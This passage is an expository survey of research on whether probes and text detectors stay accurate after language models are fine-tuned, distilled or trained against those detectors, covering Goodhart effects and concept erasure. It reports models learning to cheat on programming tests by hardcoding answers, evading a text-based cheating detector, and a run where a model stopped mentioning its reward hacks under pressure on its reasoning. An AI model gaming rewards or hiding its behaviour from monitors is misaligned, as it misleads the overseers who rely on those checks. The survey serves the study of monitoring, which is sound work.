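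Duan gives two possible reasons for the first result. The personal-information probes may depend on small details of the text, which fine-tuning displaces more easily than broad concepts such as harmfulness. Two of the seven fine-tuned versions had also been trained to handle personal information differently. The first reason probably matters more, because in the follow-up grid these probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUC after every kind of update, including safety training. The harmfulness probes' losses did depend on what the update targeted, since they came mainly after safety training and were only 0.017 after privacy training.

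The stability of the refusal probes is less surprising given that their labels mark whether a prompt is unsafe, not whether the model refuses it. A model trained to refuse unsafe requests still has to distinguish them from harmless ones, so the training probably preserves that distinction. The same could be true of sycophancy. A model that has learned to correct users must still recognize when a user is wrong, so a probe for false statements might still work after the edit, even if a probe for whether the model is about to agree does not.

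None of these updates was designed with the probes in mind. An edit trained against the detector could do more damage.

### Probes that survived much heavier training

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found hardly any loss after far more extensive fine-tuning. The study used four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each with a probe that distinguished unsafe prompts from safe ones that only sound alarming. The prompts came from XSTest, which Duan also used for the refusal probes.

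Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model. One was the developer's chat version, and the other was a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made by *distillation*, fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples produced with DeepSeek's larger model R1. On types of XSTest prompt held out from training, the probes' AUC started at 0.88 to 0.93 and changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. On prompts from another collection, OR-Bench, it changed by between −0.015 and +0.053.

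This happened even though the activations had moved enough to rotate the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one by 17 to 35 degrees. The probe's score is w · x + b, which doesn't change when x moves perpendicular to w, so part of the rotation had no effect on the score.

The rest of the rotation also lowers the AUC only modestly. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts follow two normal distributions with equal standard deviations, and their means are d standard deviations apart. Then the AUC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. In the simplest case, a rotation by an angle θ shrinks the separation to d × cos θ. If a probe trained on the successor would have an AUC of 0.93, d is about 2.09. A rotation of 35 degrees reduces d to 1.71, which gives an AUC of 0.89. The probes moved to the distilled models kept 88% to 98% of the separation,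 more than the 82% to 86% this calculation predicts.

Tsatsos also measured 38 directions unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How", and found that distillation had rotated them by similar amounts. The angle of rotation did not predict how much AUC a probe would lose, so a developer should measure the probe's accuracy directly.

### Can both results be right?

Tsatsos tested only probes for unsafe prompts, which were also the most stable probes in Duan's study, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to. Neither result suggests that a personal-information probe would survive distillation.

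The two studies differed in other ways too. Unsafe prompts became easier to identify in the successors, where in all eight cases a fresh probe did better than the original probe had done on the base model. That could have offset some losses. Tsatsos also used plain prompts and averaged the activations over the last eight tokens, while Duan used the chat format and only the last token. Fine-tuning may change the activations more at that point, because a chat model is about to begin its reply. The choice of layer is an unlikely explanation, because a similar test at every layer of Tsatsos's models found no loss greater than 0.030.

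However, Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, got a worse result for unsafe prompts as well. They trained XSTest probes on two Qwen2.5 models, including the 7B model that Duan used, and fine-tuned the models to refuse harmful requests. With only 256 or 512 training examples, the AUC of ordinary probes fell by about 0.05 to 0.10.

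Bakker and Louizos averaged the loss over six layers, while Duan mostly reported medians, so a few bad layers would affect Bakker and Louizos's figures more. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since Duan's refusal probes dropped sharply in at most 12% of the fine-tuning cells. The training data or settings may have mattered more. A few hundred examples did more harm here than DeepSeek's 800,000 did in the other study, so a developer cannot assume a small edit is safe for the probe.

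### Relative representations

Bakker and Louizos tested a method meant to make probes less dependent on a particular model. They run a fixed set of reference texts, called *anchors*, through the model. For each new text, they compute the angle between its activations and those of each anchor, and give the probe these angles as input. With 300 anchors, every text becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. Their main version combines the activations from several layers before computing the angles.

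| Model | Ordinary probe | Anchored probe, one layer | Anchored probe, six layers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.0–9.8 | 4.0–7.4 | 3.3–4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.8–8.1 | 6.5–13.0 | 0.1–1.2 |

*Average loss of AUC after refusal training, in points.*

If an edit rotates all the activations together, their angles to the anchors stay the same only if the anchors rotate too. The results in the table use anchor activations saved from the original model, so a shared rotation doesn't explain them. When Bakker and Louizos recomputed the anchor activations on the fine-tuned model, the version that combines layers was usually no better and sometimes worse. Much of the benefit may come from combining layers, because the single-layer version did worse than ordinary probes on the larger model.

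Anchored probes also work between models with no shared training history. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have activations of the same size, but an ordinary probe for trivia answers trained on one does no better than chance on the other. Anchored probes transferred well between them, keeping at least 85% of their above-chance AUC across the main tasks. This suggests that ordinary probes worked in Tsatsos's study because each successor had inherited its base model's internal coordinates, as an edited model also does.

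The anchored probes sometimes failed. One set, trained to predict whether a model would solve a math problem, had an AUC of 52.4 out of 100 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, where guessing would score 50. Probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached 78.7. So a detector built from another model can find almost nothing even when the information is easy to read from the activations.

### What happens to a fixed threshold

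Most of this evidence is about AUC, but a removal score depends on a fixed threshold. Duan also measured the share of true cases caught at a 5% false-positive rate, which fell by a median of 14 points for the personal-information probes and 2 points for the refusal probes. But the threshold for that measure is reset for each model, so, like AUC, it would not reveal the uniform shift in the invented table.

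Tsatsos reports results at an unchanged threshold. On the base models, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68%. Their AUC for distinguishing these prompts from toxic ones changed by no more than 0.042, so they ranked prompts about as well as before despite the higher false-positive rate.

If removing a behavior also raises the detector's false-positive rate, the measured reduction would be smaller than the real one. In the running example, suppose prevalence fell from 40% to 8.2% and sensitivity stayed at 0.90, but the false-positive rate rose from 0.05 to 0.15. The detector would flag about 21% of the edited model's conversations instead of 12%. The developer would report that sycophancy fell by about 46%, when it actually fell by 79%.

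A threshold can miss far more unsafe prompts on new texts, even if the model stays the same. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, but on the same base models it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. The invented example, where sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.225, ends within this range. An edited model's replies to familiar prompts should usually differ less from the old replies than OR-Bench differs from XSTest, so a drop this large is closer to a bad case than a typical one.

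### Text detectors on new topics and new writers

A text classifier avoids the problem of changing activations, but unfamiliar kinds of text can reduce its accuracy just as much. The best evidence comes from detectors of machine-written text. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to distinguish human from machine writing. On familiar kinds of text from the MAGE collection, it had an AUC of 0.982 and caught 80% of the machine-written texts at a 1% false positive rate.

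They then trained the detector on nine of the ten MAGE topics and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each topic. The average AUC was still 0.934, but the detector now caught only 59% of the machine-written texts at a 1% false positive rate, and 27% for one topic.

Those figures use a new threshold for each topic. The detector gave 60% of the human texts a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-written, so a fixed threshold of 0.95 would have misclassified them. AUC stayed high because most machine texts scored even higher.

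Results were usually worse when the topic and generator both changed. A detector trained on another collection, MIRAGE, had an AUC of 0.920 on FAID, a collection of academic writing, but caught only 4% of the machine texts at a 1% false positive rate. Training on several collections at once narrowed the gap somewhat but did not close it.

An edit changes the model that writes the text but normally not the topics, because the developer uses the same prompts. FAID tested both kinds of change. Its detector classified texts as human, machine or mixed with 93.7% accuracy on familiar data, 92.7% on new generators, 72.7% on new topics, and 67.7% when both were new. The small drop for new generators is encouraging for text detectors, since an edited model is at most a slightly new generator. However, this result comes from only one collection, and the earlier comparison of model families found losses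 of 6 to 35 points. An edit also deliberately changes the feature that a sycophancy detector measures, whereas the new generators in FAID were not designed to make their text look less machine-written.

Shen and colleagues repaired some of the damage with ten labeled examples of each class from the new topic. This raised the average share of machine texts caught in the MAGE test from 59% to 63%, or to 69% when they combined the adapted detector with the original. A developer could do the same with a few labeled replies from the edited model. The detector would no longer be frozen, so the developer would have to rescore the old replies with the adapted version before comparing the two models.

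## When the detector also guides the edit

Duan, Tsatsos, and Bakker and Louizos edited models without using the probes they later tested, and some of the probes lost accuracy anyway. Many developers use the detector to make the edit as well as to test it. The process then keeps any change that lowers the detector's score, even if the behavior stays the same.

### Three degrees of dependence

In the mildest case, the detector only scores the edit. The developer makes the edit using other data and runs the detector once, at the end. The detector may still be wrong about the edited model, but only because of side effects of the edit.

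A developer can also use the detector to choose among edits. For example, the developer might make ten versions of the edited model, or save one version at many points during its training, and keep the one with the lowest detection rate.

The dependence is greatest when the detector supplies the training signal. Each weight update then pushes the model toward a lower detector score, and training can continue until that score is low.

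A fall in the score is evidence of removal only to the extent that it is more likely after a removal than without one. The probabilities in this table are invented, and the last column assumes even odds of removal before anyone looks at the score:

| Role of the detector | Chance of a large fall if the behavior is gone | Chance of a large fall if it remains | Probability of removal after a large fall |
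|---|---|---|---|
| Only scores the edit | 90% | 5% | 95% |
| Selects among edits | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| Supplies the training signal | 90% | 60% | 60% |

Nobody knows the real values, and they surely vary between detectors and edits. But the third column should usually increase down the table, because each step adds chances to find a low score. Even in the bottom row, a large fall in the score is slight evidence that the edit removed the behavior.

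Some of this problem arises because the developer selects the edit with the lowest measured detection rate, and a low result can be partly luck. If ten edits all have a true detection rate of 12%, and the developer measures each on 1,000 conversations, the lowest of the ten results will be about 10.4% on average. This is the circular analysis described earlier, and measuring the selected edit on new conversations fixes it.

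Testing on new conversations does not help when the edits differ in how much they disturb the detector. Suppose real differences in the behavior give the candidates' detection rates a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and differences in the detector's accuracy alone would give them one of 4 points. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the combined standard deviation is 5 points, and the lowest rate among ten candidates will be about 7.7 points below the average. Only 9/25 of that gap, or 2.8 points, comes from a real reduction in the behavior. With 100 candidates, the gap grows to 12.5 points, of which 4.5 are real.

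Selection finds a better edit on average, and a longer search finds a slightly better one, but the score exaggerates the improvement. Selection can also fail, as in the backdoor re-evaluation, where choosing the lowest attack success rate meant choosing the wrong layer.

### Goodhart's law and score inflation

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them for control. The popular version of *Goodhart's law*, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, describes the risk well. It is too strong as a general rule, though, because some measures stay reliable even when heavily optimized.

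Education researchers have measured the effect in schools that face rewards or penalties for their pupils' test scores. They call it *score inflation* when scores rise more than pupils' knowledge of the subject does. They usually check for it by comparing the gains with results on a second test of the same subject that teachers had no reason to prepare pupils for.

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied a school district that had replaced one standardized test with another. Third graders' mathematics scores dropped by about half a school year when the new test arrived, then recovered within four years. At that point, the researchers gave the old test to a random sample of pupils, who scored about half a school year lower than pupils had when that test still counted.

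Inflation can also be partial. Koretz and Barron found in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998) that Kentucky fourth graders' reading scores on the state test rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years in the 1990s, while their scores on a national test with no consequences for schools hardly changed. In mathematics, both scores rose, but the state gains were roughly four times as large, so the state results alone would have overstated a real improvement.

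A held-out detector, or any other measure that played no part in making or choosing the edit, can provide an independent check on whether the edit worked. It has to cover the same construct as the original detector. Two sycophancy detectors can disagree because they cover different forms of sycophancy, and the held-out one may then miss a real reduction.

### Memorized templates in an English test

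A detector can start to miss a behavior once people learn what it catches, even if nobody deliberately trains against it. Some people who take the Pearson Test of English memorize essay templates with gaps for the topic, hoping the automatic scoring system will give them a higher mark than their English deserves. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes the detector that Pearson built to find such essays. On 106 test essays, the detector flagged 32 of the 55 that human readers had judged heavily templated, and none of the other 51.

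After Pearson released the detector, its detection rate declined steadily. Samant and colleagues suspected that test takers had switched to new templates rather than given them up. They read recent essays and followed social media, where influencers were telling people the algorithm had changed, and concluded that their suspicion was right. Pearson then added new templates to the detector's list. The detection rate jumped with each new release and declined again afterwards. The published chart omits the percentages.

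Pearson could have reported from the first decline alone that its detector had nearly eliminated the practice. The later jumps are good evidence against that, but they don't reliably measure how much templating remained. Part of each jump could come from better coverage, since a longer list might also catch old templates that the first version had missed.

Some of the decline was apparently real. Samant and colleagues noticed that online videos increasingly advised people to write about the actual question and check their grammar, because a template alone would no longer earn a high score. The falling detection rate therefore probably reflected both a real reduction and a larger loss of sensitivity, though we can't tell how large either was without the percentages.

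### Training against frozen and updated probes

The clearest experiment on language models is in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen. They used probes as the only signal for making models less harmful. They started with two models that readily answer harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusals had been removed.

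They trained the first probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies. The fine-tuning then repeated these steps 50 times:

1. The model writes replies to a few harmful and harmless prompts.
2. The probes score the activations behind each reply.
3. The training changes the model's weights to lower those scores, with a penalty for drifting from the original model on ordinary instructions.
4. The probes either stay as they are, continue their training on the current model's activations, or start again from scratch.

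The fourth step was the main comparison. The researchers continued training the probes on the same 1,500 labeled replies, so they needed no new labels.

To measure harmfulness, the researchers used StrongREJECT, in which a judge model reads a reply and rates from 0 to 1 how much real help it gives with a harmful request. The probes had no influence on these ratings. The table shows the averages for 40 prompts that the researchers had kept out of the training:

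| Model and detector | Before training | Frozen | Continuously updated | Retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, one probe | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B, 16 probes | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 8B, one probe | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3 8B, 16 probes | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

*Harmfulness by StrongREJECT; the 16-probe detectors are non-linear.*

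When the probes were frozen, training drove their penalty to zero. A developer who scored the edit with the same probes would have reported that harmful replies had almost disappeared, while the separate measure had fallen by only 8% to 30%. With 40 prompts, the smaller of these falls could be due to chance, but the gap between frozen and updated probes is too large to be chance in every row.

The researchers call the frozen result an instance of Goodhart's law, but the successful runs also trained against probes. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its refusals intact, scores 0.09 on the same prompts, so the best of these edits made the altered version less harmful than the model Meta released. The models trained with updated probes also stayed at 0.14 or lower under two standard attacks. That is some support for the "not elicitable" claim, though the researchers note that they did not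 try attacks designed for this kind of training.

Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the edited models' replies to harmful requests. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the edited Llama model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other replies, particularly from Mistral, were broken or repetitive text. The edited models did give harmful help less often, and they kept at least 95% of their average score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. But neither the probes nor StrongREJECT measured whether the replies to harmful requests were any good.

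The same study tested the method on honesty in Alibaba's reasoning model Qwen3-14B. It used the MASK benchmark, which first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say otherwise. The share of honest results rose from 0.47 to 0.63 after training against an updated linear probe, and to between 0.70 and 0.75 with detectors made of several probes. In this experiment, the replies stayed coherent. For example, the trained model challenged a user's false premise or admitted something the original model had concealed.

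The honesty figures are probably a little too high because the researchers chose the point in training with the highest MASK score and reported that same score, from 100 prompts. MASK was otherwise independent of the training. For harmfulness, they chose the best point in each training run with one set of prompts and reported results on another.

### A weaker test on toxic replies

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, found that a probe could guide training and remain accurate without being updated. They had Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with no safety training, write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments from online discussions. A detector picked the least and most toxic replies to each comment, and the researchers used DPO to train the model to prefer the least toxic one.

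One edit used a text classifier to pick the replies, another used a single probe, and a third averaged ten probes. The toxicity rate on 100 new comments fell from 0.23 before training to 0.11 with the classifier, 0.14 with one probe and 0.15 with ten. The probes still worked on the edited models, with AUCs of 0.977 for the single probe and 0.987 for the ten.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the text classifier also measured the toxicity rate. It had selected the training examples for the model that scored 0.11, so that model's lead over the other two could be an artifact of using the same classifier for both steps. It had also labeled the probes' training data, so the probes may have learned its mistakes. The samples were also small. If the replies before and after training are independent samples, the 95% interval for the change from 0.23 to 0.14 runs from a fall of 20 percentage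 points to a rise of 2. Wehner and Fritz warn that their results are noisy and come from a single run of each experiment.

A frozen probe was less successful in another experiment from the same paper. The researchers fine-tuned the model on toxic comments, as a developer might do with unfiltered text from the internet, and added the probe's score as a penalty. Toxicity rose from 0.22 to 0.35 with the penalty, compared with 0.38 without it. The probes used in training had an AUC of 0.942 to 0.958, slightly lower than the 0.974 after ordinary fine-tuning.

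The difference may come from which model the probes scored. In the DPO experiment, they ranked the original model's replies, as they had been trained to do, and were not used once DPO training began. In the fine-tuning experiment, as in the frozen runs at ETH Zurich, they scored a model that was changing in response to them. Wehner and Fritz suggest instead that learning to prefer one reply over another pushes the model to keep the features that distinguish them. Their experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

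### Detectors as a penalty for cheating

Programming is a harder test, because a model can earn a reward for cheating. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts and training favors those that earn the most reward. An attempt earned one point if it passed the tests that the model could see, so the model could cheat by writing the expected answers into its code, and it soon learned to. Without any penalty, 82% to 91% of its passing solutions to new problems were cheats, depending on the setting.

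The researchers then subtracted ten times a detector's score, which ran from 0 to 1, from the reward. They tried several detectors, all trained on earlier attempts by the same model. One was a simple text detector based on how often each word appeared in the code. A separate judge model, GPT-5.4, labeled which passing solutions were cheats.

At first the text detector seemed to work. Only 5.6% of passing training attempts were cheats over steps 21 to 120, but this rose to 46% over steps 121 to 240. The detector's AUC on these attempts, originally 0.96, had fallen to between 0.13 and 0.18. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the detector usually scored honest solutions higher than cheats.

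At a threshold of 0.5, the text detector would have caught 5 of the 344 cheats in the later period, a sensitivity of about 1.5%. The code still contained enough information to catch most of them. Another simple detector, which used seven features of the code and was not used in this training, had an AUC of 0.96 on the same attempts and caught 89% of the cheats.

The text detector failed more in some runs than in others. Most of the cheats came from a few of the eight runs, and the 95% interval for the detector's AUC is wide, from 0.08 to 0.78. The 46% is hard to reconcile with the raw counts of 344 cheats and 1,233 honest solutions, which would give 22%. It may be an average that weights each run equally. On new problems, cheating averaged 20% of passing solutions, with an interval from 0.5% to 48%. The results seem to show that this kind of failure can happen, but not how often it does.

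Other detectors held up much better under the same penalty:

| Detector used as the penalty | Cheats among passing solutions | Honest passing solutions per attempt | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text detector | 19.8% | 14.6% | 0.14 |
| 22 features of the code and tests | 1.2% | 33.3% | 0.98 |
| Probe on the activations while writing | 0.5% | 24.5% | 0.89 |
| Probe after asking about honesty, first labels | 1.6% | 17.4% | 0.96 |
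| Probe after asking about honesty, fuller labels | 1.1% | 29.3% | 0.91 |

*The first two columns are for new problems at steps 140 to 240, and the AUC is for passing training attempts at steps 121 to 240.*

Without a penalty, only 5% to 8% of attempts were honest passing solutions, so the successful penalties both suppressed cheating and led the model to solve more problems honestly. The judge, GPT-5.4, had also supplied most of the labels for training the detectors, so it was not fully independent, but a human check of 305 labeled attempts matched the final labels 97% of the time.

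The fourth row does not show another kind of failure. Its probe read the model's activations after a question about whether the model had responded truthfully. In ten runs that continued to step 360, cheating on new problems reached zero, but 90% of attempts contained no solution, and honest solutions had fallen to 2%. These models were no longer useful, like the model that refuses every request. The version with fuller labels avoided this failure and still solved 26% of new problems honestly late in training.

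### Less talk of hacking in Google's training run

A score can also fall because a model stops mentioning what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words related to reward hacking (earning reward through shortcuts, like the cheating on programming problems) became 61% less frequent, while solution features that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

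An evaluator who had only the first number would report that the training had removed well over half of the hacking, but the second number suggests that hacking had increased.

The third number shows how much sensitivity a detector would lose if it could catch only the hacks that the model mentions. Its sensitivity would be at most 0.888 at the start of training and 0.636 at the end. The detector would have found 28% fewer hacks if their number had stayed the same, and about 10% fewer if they had become 26% more common. Both falls are much smaller than 61%, so the model probably also used fewer such words in the hacks it did mention. If so, a plain word count would have been even more misleading than a detector that needed only one mention per hack.

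Google also looked at a comparable run after hiding the reasoning, and the frequency of hacking-related words stayed roughly constant. The drop was therefore probably caused by the pressure on the reasoning, not by some general effect of further training. The evidence is still only one small run with one comparison, and solution features associated with hacking may not be an exact measure of hacks.

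The training in the first run acted on the model's reasoning, and the word count came from that same reasoning. To judge how independent a detector is, a developer therefore has to check whether it relies on anything the training had access to.

### Training on cases that resemble the test

Even without using an evaluation's scores, a developer can let it guide an edit by writing training examples that resemble its test cases. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) compared this with other kinds of training in *Teaching Claude Why*, a study of older versions of Anthropic's Claude. One of their tests put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could misbehave. Training on similar cases improved the model's score on that test but not its behavior in separate audits. Koretz and colleagues found the same pattern in schools, where a second test served the same purpose as the audits.

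Other training carried over to situations quite unlike its examples. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas reduced the model's own misbehavior in the fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

The same good score on the fictional dilemmas therefore means more after the advice training than after training on similar dilemmas. To interpret the score, the developer has to know how the edit was made.

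### When the fall is real

Several of these experiments removed most of the behavior by training against a detector, at least on the prompts they tested. Even so, some people conclude from experiments like these that developers should never train against the tools they use to inspect a model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls doing so "the most forbidden technique". The worry is reasonable because a developer who trains against the only available detector may lose the ability to see what went wrong.

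We can't yet reliably predict which training runs will succeed. Success at ETH Zurich depended on keeping the probes up to date, but the 22-feature code detector worked as a penalty without ever being updated. High accuracy before training is not enough, because the text detector also started with an AUC of 0.96. The detector's coverage probably matters. The seven-feature detector that caught the text detector's misses worked less well as a penalty than the 22-feature one, and after 120 steps with it, 10.5% of passing solutions to new problems were cheats.

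The strength of the penalty also matters, and a detector's accuracy does not measure its effect. Jiang and colleagues reduced the penalty from ten points to half a point on a set of problems that included some with faulty tests. With one of the activation probes, cheats then made up 95% of passing solutions late in training, even though the probe's AUC was 1.00. The probe recognized the cheating almost perfectly, but the penalty was too small to cancel the reward for cheating.

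Training against a good detector with a strong enough penalty can make removal more likely. The invented table at the start of this section left this out by assuming even odds in every row. A developer might reasonably be more confident in an edit trained against a good detector than in one made without a detector, even though they learn less from that detector's final score.

Parekh and Goyal's filtered training may have removed most of the theater, but the 72% drop measured by their own detector is weak evidence that it did.

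## What a detector trained afresh on the edited model shows

An edit might fool the detector that guided it, so the developer can train a *fresh detector* from scratch on the edited model. If the fresh detector still detects the behavior when the frozen one no longer does, at least part of the fall in the frozen detector's score may have occurred because that detector stopped working, not because the behavior was removed.

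Training a sycophancy detector takes examples with and without the behavior, but a well-edited model produces few sycophantic replies. The developer can instead run the pre-edit model's stored replies through the edited model and train a probe on the activations, or train the probe to recognize whether the user's statement is false, which depends only on the prompt. Either way, the probe tests whether the edited model's activations still contain information related to sycophancy, not whether the model is still sycophantic.

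Such information often survives. Duan's fresh probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, and in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, harmful and harmless replies remained separable after the frozen probe had stopped flagging either. Recovery can also be partial. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), further training on programming lowered a frozen probe's score from 0.864 to 0.714, while refitting the probe at each stage limited the drop to 0.792, recovering about half of the loss.

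### Two early results

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained small neural networks to classify tweets without using the author's race, gender or age. In one experiment, they trained a network to predict whether a tweet's sentiment was positive. They also trained a second classifier, the *adversary*, to predict the author's race (estimated from location and wording) from the network's internal representation, and trained the network to make the adversary fail. The data were balanced, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

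After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then kept the network fixed and trained a new classifier with the adversary's design on the same tweets. It reached 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets not used in the training, accuracy was 59.7%.

| Main task and hidden attribute | New classifier's accuracy after ordinary training | After training against an adversary |
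|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions of other users, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions of other users, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions of other users, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Judging by the new classifiers' accuracy, the training eliminated only 16% to 59% of the accuracy above chance, even though the adversary's accuracy ended near 50% in all four cases, which suggested complete removal. The adversary had kept learning throughout, so updating a detector during an edit does not always prevent it from overstating removal. Using five adversaries at once lowered the new classifier's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, still above chance.

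A year later, in *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Earlier researchers had defined a word's gender bias as its position along the direction from "she" to "he". One of their methods set this position to zero for words that should be neutral, such as "nurse". Another trained new embeddings that concentrated gender information in a single number, which users could leave out.

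Both methods greatly reduced bias by that definition. Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words that had originally been most biased, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them to predict the direction of the bias, and tested it on the other 4,000. Accuracy was 88.9% with the first method, down from 98.3% on the original embeddings, and 96.5% with the second, down from 98.7%. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

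The edit was designed to reduce bias under the old definition, and its success was measured by the same definition, so the measured bias was almost bound to fall. But the new classifier's labels also came from that definition. Its accuracy shows that the original classification could be recovered from the edited embeddings. It doesn't measure how much bias a hiring program built on them would show.

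### What linear erasure guarantees

A more thorough edit would remove everything that any detector of a given type could use. *LEACE* (2023) does this for linear classifiers, which include most probes. It relies on a theorem that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average activations are the same for every class.

One half of the proof starts from the fact that a linear classifier's average output for a class equals its output for the class's average activations. If the loss function is convex, as the usual ones are, the average loss can't be lower than the loss at that average output. The classifier therefore does no better than if every example had its class's average activations. When the class averages are equal, those examples would all be identical, so the classifier couldn't tell the classes apart. LEACE makes the class averages equal with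 the smallest possible change to the activations.

The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose an activation is −2 or +2 equally often for sycophantic replies, and −1 or +1 equally often for honest ones. Both averages are zero, but a rule that labels a reply sycophantic when its activation is more than 1.5 from zero is always right. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so the model may still be able to use the information. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking every nonlinear classifier without ruining the activations is intractable, unless the developer knows in detail how the data were generated.

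Even for linear detectors, the guarantee does not extend to AUC. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can have the same average in both groups and still be informative by AUC. Suppose nine true cases score +1 and one scores −9, while nine non-cases score −1 and one scores +9. Both groups average zero, so a probe trained in the usual way would learn to ignore the score, even though the score's AUC is 0.81.

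The averages can also differ within subgroups. *LEACE* erased gender from a language model's representations of short biographies, then used the representations to predict people's professions. The gap between how reliably the classifier recognized men and women in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the edited representations raised the gap to 0.158. A likely reason is that the overall averages for men and women now matched, but the averages for, say, male and female nurses did not.

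Finally, LEACE estimates the class averages from a sample. Suppose the two classes differ by 3 standard deviations in a space of 4,000 dimensions that vary equally and independently, and the developer has 1,000 examples of each class. The random error in the estimated difference has a length of about √(2 × 4,000 / 1,000), or 2.8. The estimated direction is then about 43 degrees off, and deleting it leaves a true difference of about 2.1 standard deviations. A linear probe trained on the same sample would do no better than chance, but one trained on enough new examples could reach an AUC of about 0.93. If the developer used 100,000 examples of each class for the erasure, the new probe could reach only about 0.58.

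Researchers who erased concepts from language models then trained new linear classifiers to detect those concepts. Accuracy was at chance when they trained a classifier on the examples used for the removal, but higher when they trained it on different examples from the same source. A developer should therefore train the fresh detector on data not used in the edit.

### Probes that pick up the wrong features

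Erasing what a probe finds can also damage the model. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, consider a representation in which some features depend on the unwanted concept and others on the model's main task. They prove that a probe for the concept may also use the task features if these help to separate the examples closest to the boundary, even when the concept features alone would give it 100% accuracy. Deleting the probe's direction then removes some of the task features along with some of the concept features.

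They tested this on *iterative nullspace projection*, which trains a probe, deletes its direction, and repeats until probes stop working. They applied it to classifiers that did not use the concept, so a correct removal would have changed nothing. On a dataset about contradictions between sentences, the method eventually reduced the classifier to guessing whenever the concept and the task were correlated. In a test with artificial text, stopping early left a classifier that relied on the concept more than the original had.

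LEACE makes much smaller changes than nullspace projection. To erase part-of-speech information from the language model BERT, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of nullspace projection deleted 360 and still left some of the information. Kumar and colleagues suspect that all probe-based methods have similar problems, but they showed the damage only for older methods.

Kumar and colleagues' argument also makes a fresh detector's accuracy harder to interpret. If the concept and task labels agree in 80% of examples, a probe can be right 80% of the time using only information about the task. They show that a probe can have exactly the same accuracy on a representation that contains the concept and on one that doesn't. In a sycophancy test where most of the false statements concerned medicine, a fresh probe might only detect whether a question is about medicine.

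### Success without the behavior

A flexible probe can also learn the answers itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they assigned each word a random label and trained probes to predict it. Grammar doesn't help predict random labels, so a probe has to memorize the label for each word.

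| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference ("selectivity") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes score equally well on the real task, but the neural network probe could have scored almost as well by memorizing. After an edit, a fresh probe could likewise memorize which statements are false if the same few hundred false statements appear in both the training and the test conversations. Using new statements in the test prevents this.

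*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the random-label check's assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe and not the representation. The paper tested a different kind of probe, which scored 74.5% on random labels. That score made it look the least selective of the probes compared, although another test had suggested the opposite.

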